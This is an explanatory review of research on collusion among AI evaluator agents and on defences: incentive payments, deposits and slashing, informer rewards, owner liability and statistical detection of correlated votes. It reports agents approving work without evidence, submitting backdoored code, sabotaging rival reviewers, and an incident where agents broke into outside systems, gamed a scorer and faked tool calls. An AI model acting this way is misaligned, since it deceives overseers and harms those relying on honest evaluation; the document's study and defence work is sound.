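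The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes each and tested it on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. Among individual verdicts, unsupported acceptance fell from 72.5% to 5.5%. Task success was 87.0% before training and 86.5% after. The improvement also held under a reworded rule and with message limits of 100 and 400 characters, where both agents accepted without the log in at most 1.7% of episodes.

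Because trained agents rejected more work, they were told more than three times as often as untrained agents that a rejection was wrong. They wrote a note relaxing the rule after 32% of these corrections, compared with 78% before training. When they wrote one, they accepted work in the next episode only 9% of the time, compared with 72% before training. A trained agent paired with an untrained one accepted work without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts. The untrained partner still did so in 69%, so one trained reviewer could stop a pair from approving work together but did not change its partner's behavior.

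Following the rule did much less to help agents recognise bad work. Luo and colleagues report that trained agents rejected 70.4% of faulty work, up from 25.0%, but these figures include games in which the log could not arrive, where trained agents rejected nearly everything, good or bad. In games where agents could send complete logs, the reported percentages imply that trained reviewers accepted 15 of 28 faulty pieces of work, compared with 18 of 26 before training. This improvement is small and based on few cases, and reviewers can still miss a mistake after reading the log.

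All of these results come from variations on one game, with two agents and a rule that a program can check. Luo and colleagues report that their model colluded less than any of the ten models in the original study, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6. The comparison favours their model because only theirs had trained on the game. It is unknown whether an agent trained to wait for a log would also wait for a test report or a signed receipt.

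### Choosing friendly reviewers

Shi and colleagues' agents gained by approving work that was usually good. *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews*, presented at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, instead gave agents an incentive to get bad work past review. The agents wrote code and reviewed one another's over ten rounds, and could profit from submitting code with a backdoor, a hidden flaw that someone can exploit later. The study tested seven models in 90 randomised simulations and gave the agents little built-in help with coordinating.

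Six of the seven models responded to the incentive, submitting impaired code in 34.9% to 75.9% of attempts. GPT-5 mostly refused, submitting it in 10% of attempts or less. Saboteurs running GPT, Gemini and Claude models sent 29.2% to 38.5% of their review requests to other saboteurs, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

That is a clear preference, but a ring whose members knew one another could have chosen allies every time. Choosing a sympathetic reviewer does no harm unless that reviewer then passes bad code, which the rate of requests alone doesn't measure. Still, the finding matters for any market that lets sellers choose their evaluators, because if agents drift towards lenient reviewers without a plan, a seller may get lenient evaluations without having to arrange them.

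### Rings that also sabotage outsiders

An evaluator can help an ally by praising its work or by marking down its competitors. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied both tactics in simulated conferences where every agent was an author and a reviewer. Only about the top 27% of papers were accepted, so a reviewer who pushed a rival's paper below the cutoff freed a place for another.

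An agent has more to gain from sabotaging outsiders' papers in this way if it belongs to a ring. A lone saboteur cannot choose which rejected paper takes the vacated place, so it gains only if that paper happens to be its own. If five agents with equal numbers of papers count one another's successes as their own, each agent's expected gain from sabotage is five times as large, while the risk of punishment is the same.

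The researchers ran 90 conferences to see whether language models would go beyond that motive, using agents from two model families, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.7-Flash. Each conference had 50 agents and lasted ten rounds, and most included two rings of five. In the prompt, the researchers told ring members that they belonged to an informal alliance and listed the available choices: an honest score, a score two levels lower for a rival, or the top score for an ally. A dishonest score had a 1% chance of being audited, and the penalty was a two-round suspension.

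The table shows how often reviewers took an opportunity to sabotage when every agent could submit the same number of papers.

| Model and goal given to ring members | Ring members | Other reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, count the whole ring's papers | 75% | 12% |
| DeepSeek, count only one's own papers | 39% | 12% |
| Qwen, count the whole ring's papers | 30% | 13% |
| Qwen, count only one's own papers | 26% | 15% |

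Telling members to count only their own papers removed the extra benefit of sabotage, but 44% of the gap between members and other reviewers remained for DeepSeek and 71% for Qwen. A conventional program that calculated the best move for itself showed no gap. Li and colleagues link the result to earlier findings that language models favour their own group and are hostile to others. The effect may depend on the prompt, which still mentioned the alliance and offered sabotage as an option. This could have cued the models to act as loyal conspirators, and the experiment can't distinguish that from a general bias.

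In the DeepSeek conferences where rings could both collude and sabotage, the total quality of accepted papers was not measurably lower than in honest conferences. Overall results would therefore have revealed little, as in Zhou and colleagues' simulated conference. Checking only for inflated scores between allies would also miss the sabotage, because the evidence is in the low scores that members gave to outsiders.

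Li and colleagues measured a ring's influence in a larger simulation whose agents were conventional programs. Among 10,000 reviewers assigned at random, a ring of 20 got only 0.243% of its papers accepted through collusion. When organisers granted 30% of the bids that allies placed on one another's papers, the share rose to 71.0%. If an author has m allies and each ally's bid succeeds with probability π, the chance that at least one of them reviews the paper is at least 1 − (1 − π)^m. With 19 allies and a 10% success rate, this lower bound is 86.5%, no matter how many honest reviewers join the pool. Recruiting more evaluators therefore reduces a ring's influence only if its members cannot choose what they judge.

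### Talking about collusion and acting on it

Agents that discuss a plan to collude don't always carry it out, so their messages alone don't establish collusion. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured discussion and action separately in *COLOSSEUM*. Their agents divided up tasks and did not evaluate anyone's work. In one setting, agents acting for software engineers each knew their own skills and free hours, discussed who should take which job, and then chose jobs.

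The researchers gave two agents a private channel without telling them to collude. A language model read the conversations and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5. To measure the agents' actions, the researchers calculated each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned if it alone had chosen differently. The pair's advantage was the other agents' average regret minus the pair's average regret.

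Across 19 models, the private channel raised the conversation score by an average of 0.51 points, with a 95% interval of 0.35 to 0.71. The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel had no detectable effect on what agents did. Nakamura and colleagues call this pattern "collusion on paper". They then ran GPT-4.1-mini many more times and found a gain in advantage. However, they had chosen that model because it already looked collusive, and they treat the result as exploratory.

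Even the agents' messages may have been ordinary cooperation. In one exchange that the researchers present as unprompted collusion, an agent tells its partner which task it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicates. The simplest of the three scoring guides gives 2 points for mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so half a point is weak evidence of collusion. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra communication channel.

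When the prompt told the pair to maximise their joint reward, 15 of the 19 models gained some advantage. Other agents given such instructions failed because they coordinated poorly. A pair running Kimi K2 gained little even when the researchers let its members choose first, although better choices were available. An overseer who punished agents for their messages would therefore catch some that had achieved nothing. The overseer would also miss evaluators that reach the same forbidden verdict without messaging each other, as Claude Opus 4.6 often did in Shi and colleagues' game.

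### From simulations to deployed evaluators

Agents drift towards unsupported approval only if they remember their earlier reviews and learn how those reviews turned out. Many deployed evaluators grade one item and keep no memory of it, so they resemble the agents in the experiment's first episode, which followed the rule. Agents that review each other's code throughout a long project are much closer to the experiment as a whole. They may also face evidence rules they cannot meet, for example when a log is too long to read or a deadline leaves no time to read it.

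Outside the game, few buyers can tell an evaluator after every verdict whether the work was correct. That could slow the drift, since an obedient evaluator would hear less often that it was wrong. But the drift could also speed up if complaints about delayed work arrive at once while faults in approved work take months to appear. None of the experiments tested feedback of this kind.

Random panels would protect less against a learned habit than against an organised ring. A bribed evaluator needs enough partners on the same panel, but an agent that has learned to accept summaries does so on every panel it joins. If the operator gives all its evaluators similar feedback, most of the pool could learn the same shortcut without communicating.

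The code review and review ring studies support narrower conclusions because the researchers supplied the motive for sabotage and, in the ring study, the alliance as well. The studies show what some models do when given such an opportunity, but not how often evaluators would look for one. Detectors tested only on agents instructed to collude have the same limitation. Models also differ so much that a rate measured on one is a poor guide to the rate for another.

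At least one serious case of collusion has occurred outside a simulation, although the agents were not evaluators approving each other's work. Luo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents in an internal security evaluation at OpenAI used a software repository as a shared message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed them. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and found that they were trying to make the evaluation's scorer pass impossible tasks. Some also faked tool calls in their own transcripts. Requiring a complete log would have given an evaluator little protection against a forged one, which is why Luo and colleagues say their method needs evidence the agents cannot alter.

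## Rewards, stakes and penalties for honest voting

Luo and colleagues controlled their agents, so they could retrain them. The operator of an open market can't retrain other people's evaluators, but it can decide what they earn and lose. Economic alignment means setting these rewards and penalties so that honest voting pays best. This is difficult mainly because the operator rarely knows the right answer when payment is due, so most schemes pay each evaluator according to how its vote compares with other votes.

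### Paying for agreement

In the simplest scheme, an evaluator earns a reward of 1 when its vote matches that of a peer who judged the same item. Suppose half of all items are good, each evaluator judges correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two honest evaluators agree when both are right (64% of the time) or both are wrong (4%), so each earns 0.68 on average. If the peer is honest, honesty is the best reply, because an evaluator that reported the opposite of what it found would match only 32% of the time. But two evaluators that approve everything always agree, so each earns 1 without having to read the work.

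Adjusting the rewards to favor honesty doesn't prevent collusion. *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* (Jurca and Faltings, 2007) gives the example of customers reviewing a plumber. A positive review earns $1.54 if another customer's review is also positive, and a negative review earns $2.62 if the other is also negative. As long as the other customers are honest, telling the truth earns a customer a dollar more on average than lying, whether or not they were happy with the service. Honest reviews earn about $1.40 on average, but if all customers post negative reviews regardless of the service, each earns $2.62.

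Jurca and Faltings showed in earlier work that every scheme that compares one yes-or-no report with one other has a dishonest equilibrium that pays better than honesty. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that nobody can gain by abandoning alone.

The one-dollar margin also limits the bribes the scheme can withstand, because a customer paid more than a dollar to lie does better by lying. The payments grow in proportion to the margin, so resisting a $100 bribe would cost the operator about $140 per honest review.

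### Subtracting chance agreement

Researchers call these schemes peer prediction, because they pay each evaluator according to how well its report predicts a peer's report. Later versions also deduct money when two evaluators agree on unrelated items. Suppose one evaluator judges items 1 and 2, and another judges items 1 and 3. The first earns 1 if both give item 1 the same verdict, and loses 1 if its verdict on item 2 matches the other's verdict on item 3. Evaluators that approve everything gain nothing, because they agree on unrelated items as often as on shared ones.

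| What both evaluators do | Agreement on the shared item | Agreement on unrelated items | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Approve everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Approve only even-numbered items | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

A coalition can still beat the scheme by following a shared arbitrary rule, such as approving every even-numbered item. Its members always agree on shared items and agree on unrelated ones only half the time, so they each earn 0.50 per item, compared with 0.18 for honest evaluators. Honest evaluators also pay for the computing time they spend reading the work, and they lose money if it costs more than 0.18 per item.

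Hiding the item numbers would not help much, because a coalition could use the length of an answer or its first letter instead. Copies of one model might follow such a rule without conspiring, for example if they all favour long answers. Two honest copies that always reach the same verdict and approve half the items also earn 0.50, even when they share every mistake. The payments therefore encourage owners to run identical models.

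### When payments can resist a coalition

Jurca and Faltings improved the original scheme by comparing each report with several others. With four reviews of the plumber, a positive review earns $6.29 only if exactly two of the other three are positive. A negative review earns $12.37 only if exactly one of the other three is positive. An honest review still earns at least a dollar more on average than a dishonest one when the others are honest. Four customers who all post positive reviews earn nothing, and any one of them could gain a token payment by switching to a negative one, so their agreement is unstable. But honest customers often earn nothing either, because after good service the other three honest reviews are all positive 70% of the time.

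This works against colluders who all follow the same rule, but colluders can also take different roles, with some always posting positive reviews and others always negative ones. Jurca and Faltings prove that if everyone can collude this way, every payment rule leaves at least one dishonest arrangement stable. The operator can try to make such arrangements unprofitable, but there are too many to check.

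Payments work even less well if colluders can talk after seeing the work, as AI evaluators often can. An evaluator that knows how the others will vote can calculate which vote pays more. The answer is the same whether it thinks the work is good or bad, so no payment rule can make honest voting pay strictly more in both cases.

Jurca and Faltings get better results by assuming that everyone outside the coalition is honest. If the colluders cannot share money, payments can make honesty each colluder's best choice whatever the other colluders do. No such payments exist once the coalition exceeds half of the reporters. In 5,000 randomly generated problems, the cost of the payments began to rise exponentially when the coalition passed one third of the reporters.

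An owner of many accounts can move money between them freely, so the operator has to make honesty more profitable than lying for the accounts as a group. Jurca and Faltings found that payments could usually do this even if the owner controlled all but one of the reporters. The cost rose steadily as the coalition grew to half of the reporters, and exponentially beyond that.

An operator of AI panels could not rely on this result directly. The calculation assumes that each of the owner's accounts reports a separate observation, but nine accounts running one model may provide only one independent opinion. The operator must also know in advance how often good and bad products satisfy customers, and honest voting must pay more than dishonest voting by a margin larger than whatever the owner could gain from a false result.

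### Deposits and challenges

Jurca and Faltings considered only rewards, because most review sites cannot fine their reviewers. Blockchain markets can also take money away. An evaluator deposits a stake to vote, and if others establish that the evaluator misbehaved, a contract confiscates some or all of the stake, which is called slashing.

Stakes make it more expensive to register fake evaluators. In the earlier pool of 80 honest evaluators, an owner needed 81 accounts for a majority. A deposit of $1,000 per account would require $81,000. The seller that Agoragentic banned had deposited only five dollars. But the owner gets the money back unless someone proves misconduct, and at an interest rate of 5%, tying up $81,000 for a day costs about $11. Most of the deterrent therefore comes from the chance of slashing, or losing the deposit as a penalty, which depends on somebody noticing the misconduct.

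*Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes paying outsiders to look for errors. After an agent submits a result, anyone can challenge it by putting up money. Verifiers then rule on the dispute, and a successful challenger takes the agent's deposit. Challenging is worthwhile only if the deposit B exceeds F/P, where F is the cost of a challenge and P is the probability that the result contains an error. If a challenge costs $20 and 5% of results are wrong, the deposit must be more than $400.

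As agents become more reliable, challengers have less reason to check them. If only 1% of results are wrong, the required deposit rises to $2,000. Shi and Joo suggest subsidising challengers where errors seem too rare to be worth looking for. Their condition makes checking profitable, but an agent with enough to gain from cheating may still risk losing its deposit.

Shi and Joo, who work for the company developing the protocol, report no experiments. Their argument also assumes that for every wrong result, someone can find the error and prove it at a reasonable cost. That is plausible when a program fails a test, but less so when evaluators disagree about the quality of an essay.

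The verifiers who settle a challenge could also collude, so Shi and Joo allow anyone to challenge a ruling before a new verifier, until a ruling goes unchallenged. In *Collusion-Proof Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Braun and Haeusle (2023) criticise a two-level design by Chainlink, a network that supplies outside data to blockchains. They argue that the second level inherits the first level's collusion problem, because Chainlink's paper assumes that second-level voters are honest. Shi and Joo's appeals have a similar weakness if the same coalition can supply verifiers at each stage.

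### Sealed votes and payment by the median

The sealed votes described earlier stop evaluators from copying one another, which deposits don't do. In this method, called commit-reveal voting, each evaluator submits a fingerprint computed from its vote and a random number. After the deadline, it reveals both, and a program checks them against the fingerprint. Without the random number, anyone could compute the fingerprints of both possible votes in a yes-or-no vote and see which one matched. Members of a coalition can still agree on a vote beforehand and prove that they kept the agreement by showing one another their votes and random numbers before the deadline.

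In the network that Yang and colleagues built, which pays evaluators for being close to the median, they divide 100 tokens per task in proportion to a weight:

w = exp(−(s − M)² / 2σ²)

Here s is the evaluator's score, M is the median of all scores, and σ is between 1 and 1.5 times the median distance of the scores from M. An evaluator whose score equals M has a weight of 1, and the weight falls quickly as the score moves away from M.

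Suppose five honest evaluators score a model at 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62, while four colluders all score it at 90. The median is 62, and the colluders earn almost nothing. If one of the honest evaluators joins them, the median becomes 90. More than half the scores are now identical, so σ is zero and every other score has no weight. The five colluders earn 20 tokens each, and the four remaining honest evaluators earn nothing.

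Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work, uses a similar principle. It is divided into markets called subnets, where "miners" run AI models and validators score their output. Its Yuma consensus program calculates the stake-weighted median of each miner's scores and lowers scores that are far out of line. Suppose validators with 60% of the stake score a miner at 0.2, while the miner's allies, with the other 40%, score it at 0.9. The median is 0.2, so Yuma lowers the allies' scores to 0.2. Validators also earn less if they repeatedly stray from the median. If the allies hold the 60% instead, the median is 0.9 and the honest validators earn less.

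*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) measured how few participants could control such a vote, using data on 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held 51% of the stake. Many of the other wallets belonged to miners, which makes that figure look more extreme, but even among validators alone, the richest 1% held 65% of the stake on average. One owner can also have several wallets, so control may have been even more concentrated.

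Validators' earnings correlated strongly with their stake (0.80 to 0.95 across subnets) and less with their performance scores (about 0.5), which measure closeness to the median rather than accuracy. Lui and Sun measured how easily a coalition could gain control, but did not report that one had done so. They work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI, and their data end the day before Bittensor changed how it values subnets.

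### Penalties for voting with the minority

An operator that cannot tell which votes are dishonest may slash everyone who votes with the minority. This also punishes honest evaluators, even before a coalition has a majority. The table shows how often an honest evaluator that correctly rejects bad work ends up in the minority on the earlier panel of nine. Each honest evaluator on that panel is right 70% of the time, and each colluder always approves bad work.

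| Colluders on the panel | Correct rejections that incur a penalty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 5 | 100% |

Increasing the penalty doesn't restore the incentive to be honest. Suppose evaluators in the majority earn R, those in the minority lose L, and an evaluator believes the panel will approve the work with probability q. On average, voting to approve earns qR − (1 − q)L, and voting to reject earns (1 − q)R − qL. Approval pays better whenever q is above one half, however large R and L are. A higher penalty only increases what an evaluator loses, on average, by rejecting bad work that the rest of the panel seems likely to approve.

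Where stakes determine voting power, repeated slashing also entrenches the coalition. Suppose a coalition holds 55% of the stake, and the minority loses 10% of its stake each time it is outvoted. After ten such votes, the coalition holds 78% of the remaining stake, even if neither side receives the confiscated money. This leaves the least voting power with the evaluators who have the best evidence of the coalition's behaviour.

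Penalising evaluators for disagreeing with the majority can punish correct votes even when nobody colludes. If eight honest evaluators miss a fault because they share a blind spot and the ninth reports it, the ninth loses its stake. Basing rewards and penalties on randomly audited items avoids this problem, but the operator then needs a way to establish the correct answer without relying on the vote.

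### Bribes that cost almost nothing

Rewards for voting with the majority make one form of bribery cheap. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, described this "p + epsilon" attack in 2015. Suppose each evaluator earns $1 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. A seller of bad work promises $1.10 to every evaluator that votes to approve the work, but pays only if the panel rejects it.

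| An evaluator's vote | Earnings if the panel rejects | Earnings if the panel approves |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | $1.00 | $0 |
| Approve, without the seller's offer | $0 | $1.00 |
| Approve, with the seller's offer | $1.10 | $1.00 |

With the offer in place, each evaluator earns more by approving, whatever the others do. If all nine evaluators reason this way, they approve the work and the seller owes nothing. To make the promise credible, the seller only needs to have $9.90 available, which a blockchain contract can hold. The evaluators don't have to trust or contact one another, so they don't need to exchange messages that an overseer could intercept.

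Braun and Haeusle show that conditional bribes also work when voters would lose money from a wrong decision. They analyse organisations in which the owners of a digital token vote on whether to confiscate the deposit of a service provider that has cheated them. Acquittal would reduce the value of their tokens. The provider offers each owner a tiny sum for voting to acquit, and promises to cover the owner's whole loss, plus a little extra, if that owner's vote is decisive.

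Accepting the offer is then best for every owner. If they all accept, no single vote is decisive, and the provider pays only the tiny sums. With 100 owners and a bribe of $1 each, the provider could save a $10,000 deposit for $100, not counting any fall in the deposit's value. A larger deposit doesn't help, because it gives the provider more to gain from bribery.

The analysis assumes that voters care only about money and that the briber can reach them cheaply. Braun and Haeusle argue that a large, scattered electorate may be safe because finding the voters costs too much. An agent marketplace has less of this protection if its registry lists every evaluator's address. But AI evaluators don't always take the best-paid option. In Shi, Zhang and Yang's experiment, Gemini 3.7 Flash reportedly stopped approving unsupported work when the researchers paid it simply for approving. Braun and Haeusle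 propose randomizing how much each vote counts or obscuring how people voted, though secret ballots create their own governance problems.

A March 2025 dispute on the betting site Polymarket shows how a vote with financial penalties can go wrong among human voters. Polymarket settles contested bets by a vote of people who hold a token called UMA. Votes are weighted by the amount each holder stakes and sealed until a deadline, and holders who vote with the minority lose a small part of their stake. In a market with about $7 million in bets, the holders ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April, although the two governments had not signed one.

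Users accused one large holder of using three accounts to cast about five million tokens, roughly a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling contradicted its own clarification of the bet but refused refunds. The accusation concerned concentrated voting power rather than bribes, so the case is not an example of Buterin's attack. A quarter of the votes could not have decided the outcome alone, but the penalty gave the other holders a reason to back whichever side they expected to win. It is impossible to tell from the result how many did so.

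### Rewards for informers

A coalition becomes harder to maintain if its members can profit by betraying it. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewards of this kind for embodied agents, which are AI systems that control robots or vehicles. Every agent pays a deposit when it joins. The first agent to report a coalition it belongs to receives the other members' deposits. To make a report, an agent must put up a second deposit, which it loses if the report proves false. Cryptographic signatures and anonymous payment addresses hide the informer's identity.

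In simulations with ten agents and a payment of 100 for each completed task, all three language models tested colluded whenever there was no deposit. With the models set to give their most predictable responses, a deposit of 1,000 ended collusion by Gemini 3.1 Pro, while DeepSeek V3.2 needed 2,000. At the most random setting, only deposits of 3,000 to 4,000 brought collusion close to zero for every model. At a deposit of 1,000, DeepSeek's collusion rate was 63% with anonymous reporting and 85% without it.

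Liu and colleagues also tested the reporting rule with two robot arms competing for blocks and a robot car that could obstruct them. Without the rule, the car invited the arms to bid for its help. With it, the agents declared they would not collude, and some looked for colluders to report.

The models may not have been responding to the incentives as the theory describes. Liu and colleagues' proof requires a deposit of half the profit from all the tasks in the system. With 1,000 tasks paying 100 each, that could be up to 50,000, yet the models mostly stopped colluding at a small fraction of that. Perhaps they took the rule as a sign that collusion was unacceptable. If so, a model trained to maximise its income might behave differently.

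Rewards for informers also create an incentive to make false accusations. Suppose an agent invents a coalition of n members, again counting itself. If each deposit is D and the manager wrongly believes the accusation with probability p, the accuser expects to earn p(n − 1)D − (1 − p)D. The accuser profits on average when p is greater than 1/n. For example, an agent that accuses four innocent others profits on average if the manager is fooled more than 20% of the time.

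Liu and colleagues argue that a large enough deposit makes false accusations unprofitable, but under their formula the reward grows with the deposit, so the deposit's size does not affect whether lying is profitable. Profitability depends on the accuracy of the manager, which they assume is honest and rarely mistaken. In each simulation run, the manager accepted the one genuine report and rejected the two false ones, so they did not test what happens when the manager makes mistakes.

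Mistakes would be more likely with evaluators than with robots. A manager can see whether a car is blocking an arm, but five approvals of a faulty program look much the same whether the evaluators colluded or shared a blind spot. An accuser could exploit that by reporting evaluators that run on the same model. Rewards for informing would do nothing about an owner who controls the whole coalition, because its accounts have no separate interests. They also wouldn't help much with agents that had silently drifted towards the same habit, because those agents would have no agreement to reveal.

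### Making owners liable

Another approach is to penalise the person behind the agents. In *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), agents vote on working rules, software carries them out, and people judge misconduct. Every agent has a permanent record of its human owner, and any agent it creates inherits the same owner. When an agent misbehaves, the owner can lose their stake, and a human panel can freeze all of that owner's agents.

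Ruan and Zhang's condition for deterring a single agent is that the chance of detection, multiplied by the amount the owner would forfeit, must exceed the profit from cheating. If cheating brings in $1,000 and overseers catch it 20% of the time, the owner must stand to lose more than $5,000. Tying agents to owners strengthens this deterrent because a banned owner cannot simply return under new account names. If owners register truthfully, it also reveals when one person owns many fake evaluators.

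Ruan and Zhang argue more broadly that if each agent is accountable to its owner, the agents as a group will act in line with what people want. They acknowledge that this assumes most owners act in good faith. An obedient agent will also do what a dishonest owner wants, as the 30 fake customers on Agoragentic did for their operator. Liability deters such an owner only if somebody detects the scheme and the penalty exceeds the gain.

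Even if most evaluators in the market are honest, a few colluders can be enough to tip a panel's vote. Honest evaluators are not necessarily independent either, because their owners may all choose the same model. Ruan and Zhang warn that repeated checks catch fewer faults when the checkers share a model.

The final safeguard is the human panel that hears cases of misconduct. Ruan and Zhang calculate that corrupting it would cost 67–80% of the value of the project at stake, which they say makes bribery irrational. But an attacker who could take the whole value would still make a profit. The estimate is also based on corrupt panel members forfeiting their deposits, which happens only if a two-thirds majority votes for it. If a conditional bribe persuaded everyone, nobody would vote to punish, and the cost could be far lower. Ruan and Zhang accept that if this panel fails and most agents are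 hostile, the system has no defence.

Ruan and Zhang planned a large experiment to test the design, with 23 hypotheses registered in advance. The main version has 200 agents, 15% of them adversarial at the start. Halfway through, they add 15 more adversaries and remove 20 agents with good reputations, which would bring the adversarial share to about 23%. Five of the new adversaries vote as a bloc by submitting identical rankings, which Ruan and Zhang say is the easiest kind of coalition to detect. A fixed decision rule replaces the human judges. No condition is designed to test a dishonest majority of owners or a bribed human panel, so even a complete success would leave the central assumption untested.

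The April 2026 paper describes this experiment as still in progress and reports no results from it. Ruan and Zhang had run only pilot studies, with five agents and simulated contracts, to check that the setup worked.

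## Finding coordinated voters by correlating their votes

Slashing and owner liability both require identifying which evaluators colluded. One way to find suspects is to compare voting records. Independent evaluators will sometimes be wrong about the same item by chance, but evaluators that coordinate will usually be wrong together more often. An operator can compare these records without reading anyone's messages or knowing who owns which account.

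The method has seven steps:

1. Build a table with a row for each evaluator and a column for each item, and mark every error.
2. Estimate how likely each evaluator was to err on each item, given the item's difficulty and the evaluator's leniency, and subtract that estimate.
3. Correlate what remains for every pair of evaluators.
4. Shuffle each evaluator's errors among items of similar difficulty, many times, to find out what correlations arise without coordination.
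5. Raise the threshold for suspicion to allow for the number of pairs.
6. Group the pairs above the threshold into clusters.
7. Pass the clusters to people who can investigate them.

### Two evaluators and 200 items

Suppose evaluators A and B voted on the same 200 items with known answers. Each was wrong on 40 items (20%), and 24 of those items were the same for both. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only about 8 items (4%).

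| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 144 | 16 |
| A wrong | 16 | 24 |

The phi coefficient measures how strongly the two records of errors are related, with 0 meaning unrelated and 1 meaning identical:

φ = (24 × 144 − 16 × 16) / √(40 × 160 × 40 × 160) = 3,200 / 6,400 = 0.5

If each item independently had a 4% chance of a joint error, the standard deviation of the total would be √(200 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 2.8, and the observed 24 joint errors would be about 5.8 standard deviations above the expected 8. Shuffling the errors keeps each evaluator's total at exactly 40, which reduces the standard deviation to 2.3 and puts the result 7.1 standard deviations above expectation.

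Shared errors are better evidence of collusion than shared correct votes, since competent evaluators often agree on the right answer. But an approve-or-reject vote allows only one way to be wrong. Two evaluators who approve the same faulty program are therefore weaker evidence of collusion than two students who pick the same wrong option out of three on an exam.

### Allowing for difficulty and leniency

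Some items mislead almost everyone, so two evaluators can share many errors without coordinating. The table shows how this changes the way to interpret A and B's 24 joint errors. Each evaluator still has 40 errors in every row, and the last column uses the standard deviation from shuffling.

| Where each evaluator's errors fall | Joint errors expected by chance | Standard deviations above expectation |
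|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all 200 items | 8 | 7.1 |
| 35 on 100 hard items, 5 on 100 easy ones | 12.5 | 4.9 |
| All 40 on 80 hard items | 20 | 1.8 |

In the last row, difficulty alone would produce a phi of about 0.38, and the observed 0.5 is no longer very surprising.

Leniency has a similar effect because lenient evaluators make most of their errors on bad work. If A and B each wrongly approved 36 of 100 bad items and wrongly rejected 4 of 100 good ones, they would share about 13 errors by chance. An operator can avoid this problem by comparing errors on good and bad work separately.

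A statistical model can make both adjustments at once. In a simple version, the log-odds of an evaluator erring on an item are the item's difficulty plus the evaluator's tendency to err on that kind of work. If the model predicts a 20% chance of error, the residual is 0.8 for an error and −0.2 for a correct vote. The operator then correlates the residuals between evaluators, usually after scaling them so that easy and hard items count equally.

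The adjustment can lower correlations substantially. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), 12 AI judges scored several qualities of the same essays, and each judge's raw scores for these qualities correlated at 0.48 to 0.79. Much of that correlation came from good essays being good in several ways, and after adjustment the average was 0.26. These correlations were within each judge rather than between judges, but differences in quality can also inflate the raw agreement between two evaluators.

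The measure of difficulty also needs to suit AI evaluators, and human disagreement, though convenient, may not. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) found that, in rating summaries, difficulty for people was only weakly related to difficulty for AI judges. An operator that grouped items by human difficulty could therefore mistake difficulty specific to models for coordination.

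Estimating difficulty from the evaluators' own error rates avoids that problem but can hide a coalition. Suppose honest evaluators are wrong 30% of the time on some bad items, and 20 colluders in a pool of 100 always approve them. The pool's error rate on those items rises to 44%, so the items look harder than they are, and adjusting for difficulty removes part of the evidence of collusion. The operator can leave A and B out when estimating difficulty for that pair, but this helps little if the other 18 colluders remain in the calculation.

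### Shuffling the votes

The shuffle test shows what correlations to expect from difficulty and error rates alone. A program randomly reassigns A's errors among the items in each difficulty group, then does the same for every other evaluator. A still has as many errors in each group as before, but any item-by-item link with B disappears. After thousands of shuffles, the operator can see how often chance produces a correlation as high as the real one.

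*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applied this test to the average correlation across its whole panel. It divided 1,000 items into three groups by how much 100 human annotators had disagreed about them, and shuffled the errors 10,000 times. The average phi was 0.391 in the real data and 0.060 in the shuffled data, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and no shuffle came close to the real figure. Nobody had arranged for the judges to collude, so the result shows that honest evaluators can fail the test by a wide margin.

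Three groups are also a crude way to measure difficulty. Items within a group still differ, and any difficulty the groups fail to capture looks like dependence. When the study used ten groups, difficulty explained 13.5% of the panel's accuracy shortfall, up from 6.8%. But very small groups leave the program with few ways to rearrange the errors.

### How many votes the method needs

A pool of 200 evaluators contains 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. If the operator flags every pair whose result would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, it will flag about 995 pairs even if nobody is coordinating. According to a paper on online testing, one published test for exam copying used a fixed cutoff of 1 in 1,000, apparently without considering how many students took the exam. With 200 students, that cutoff would still wrongly flag about 20 pairs.

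The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of pairs. A pair is then flagged only if its result would occur by chance less than about 1 time in 400,000, which means roughly 4.6 standard deviations above expectation. A and B would still exceed that threshold in the first two rows of the difficulty table, but not in the third.

The higher threshold requires more data. A standard approximation, Fisher's z-transformation, gives the number of shared votes needed as

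n = 3 + [(z₁ + z₂) / artanh(φ)]²

Here z₁ is the threshold in standard deviations, z₂ sets the chance of detecting a real link (0.84 for 80%), and artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. Detecting a phi of 0.3 among 19,900 pairs takes [(4.56 + 0.84) / 0.31]² + 3, or roughly 300, shared votes per pair.

| True phi | Shared votes needed to test one pair chosen in advance | Shared votes needed when testing 19,900 pairs |
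|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 620 | 2,900 |
| 0.2 | 150 | 710 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 310 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 100 |

The approximation is rough when errors are rare. Two evaluators that are each wrong 5% of the time would share, on average, less than one error in 300 items by chance, so a single shared error could change the result considerably.

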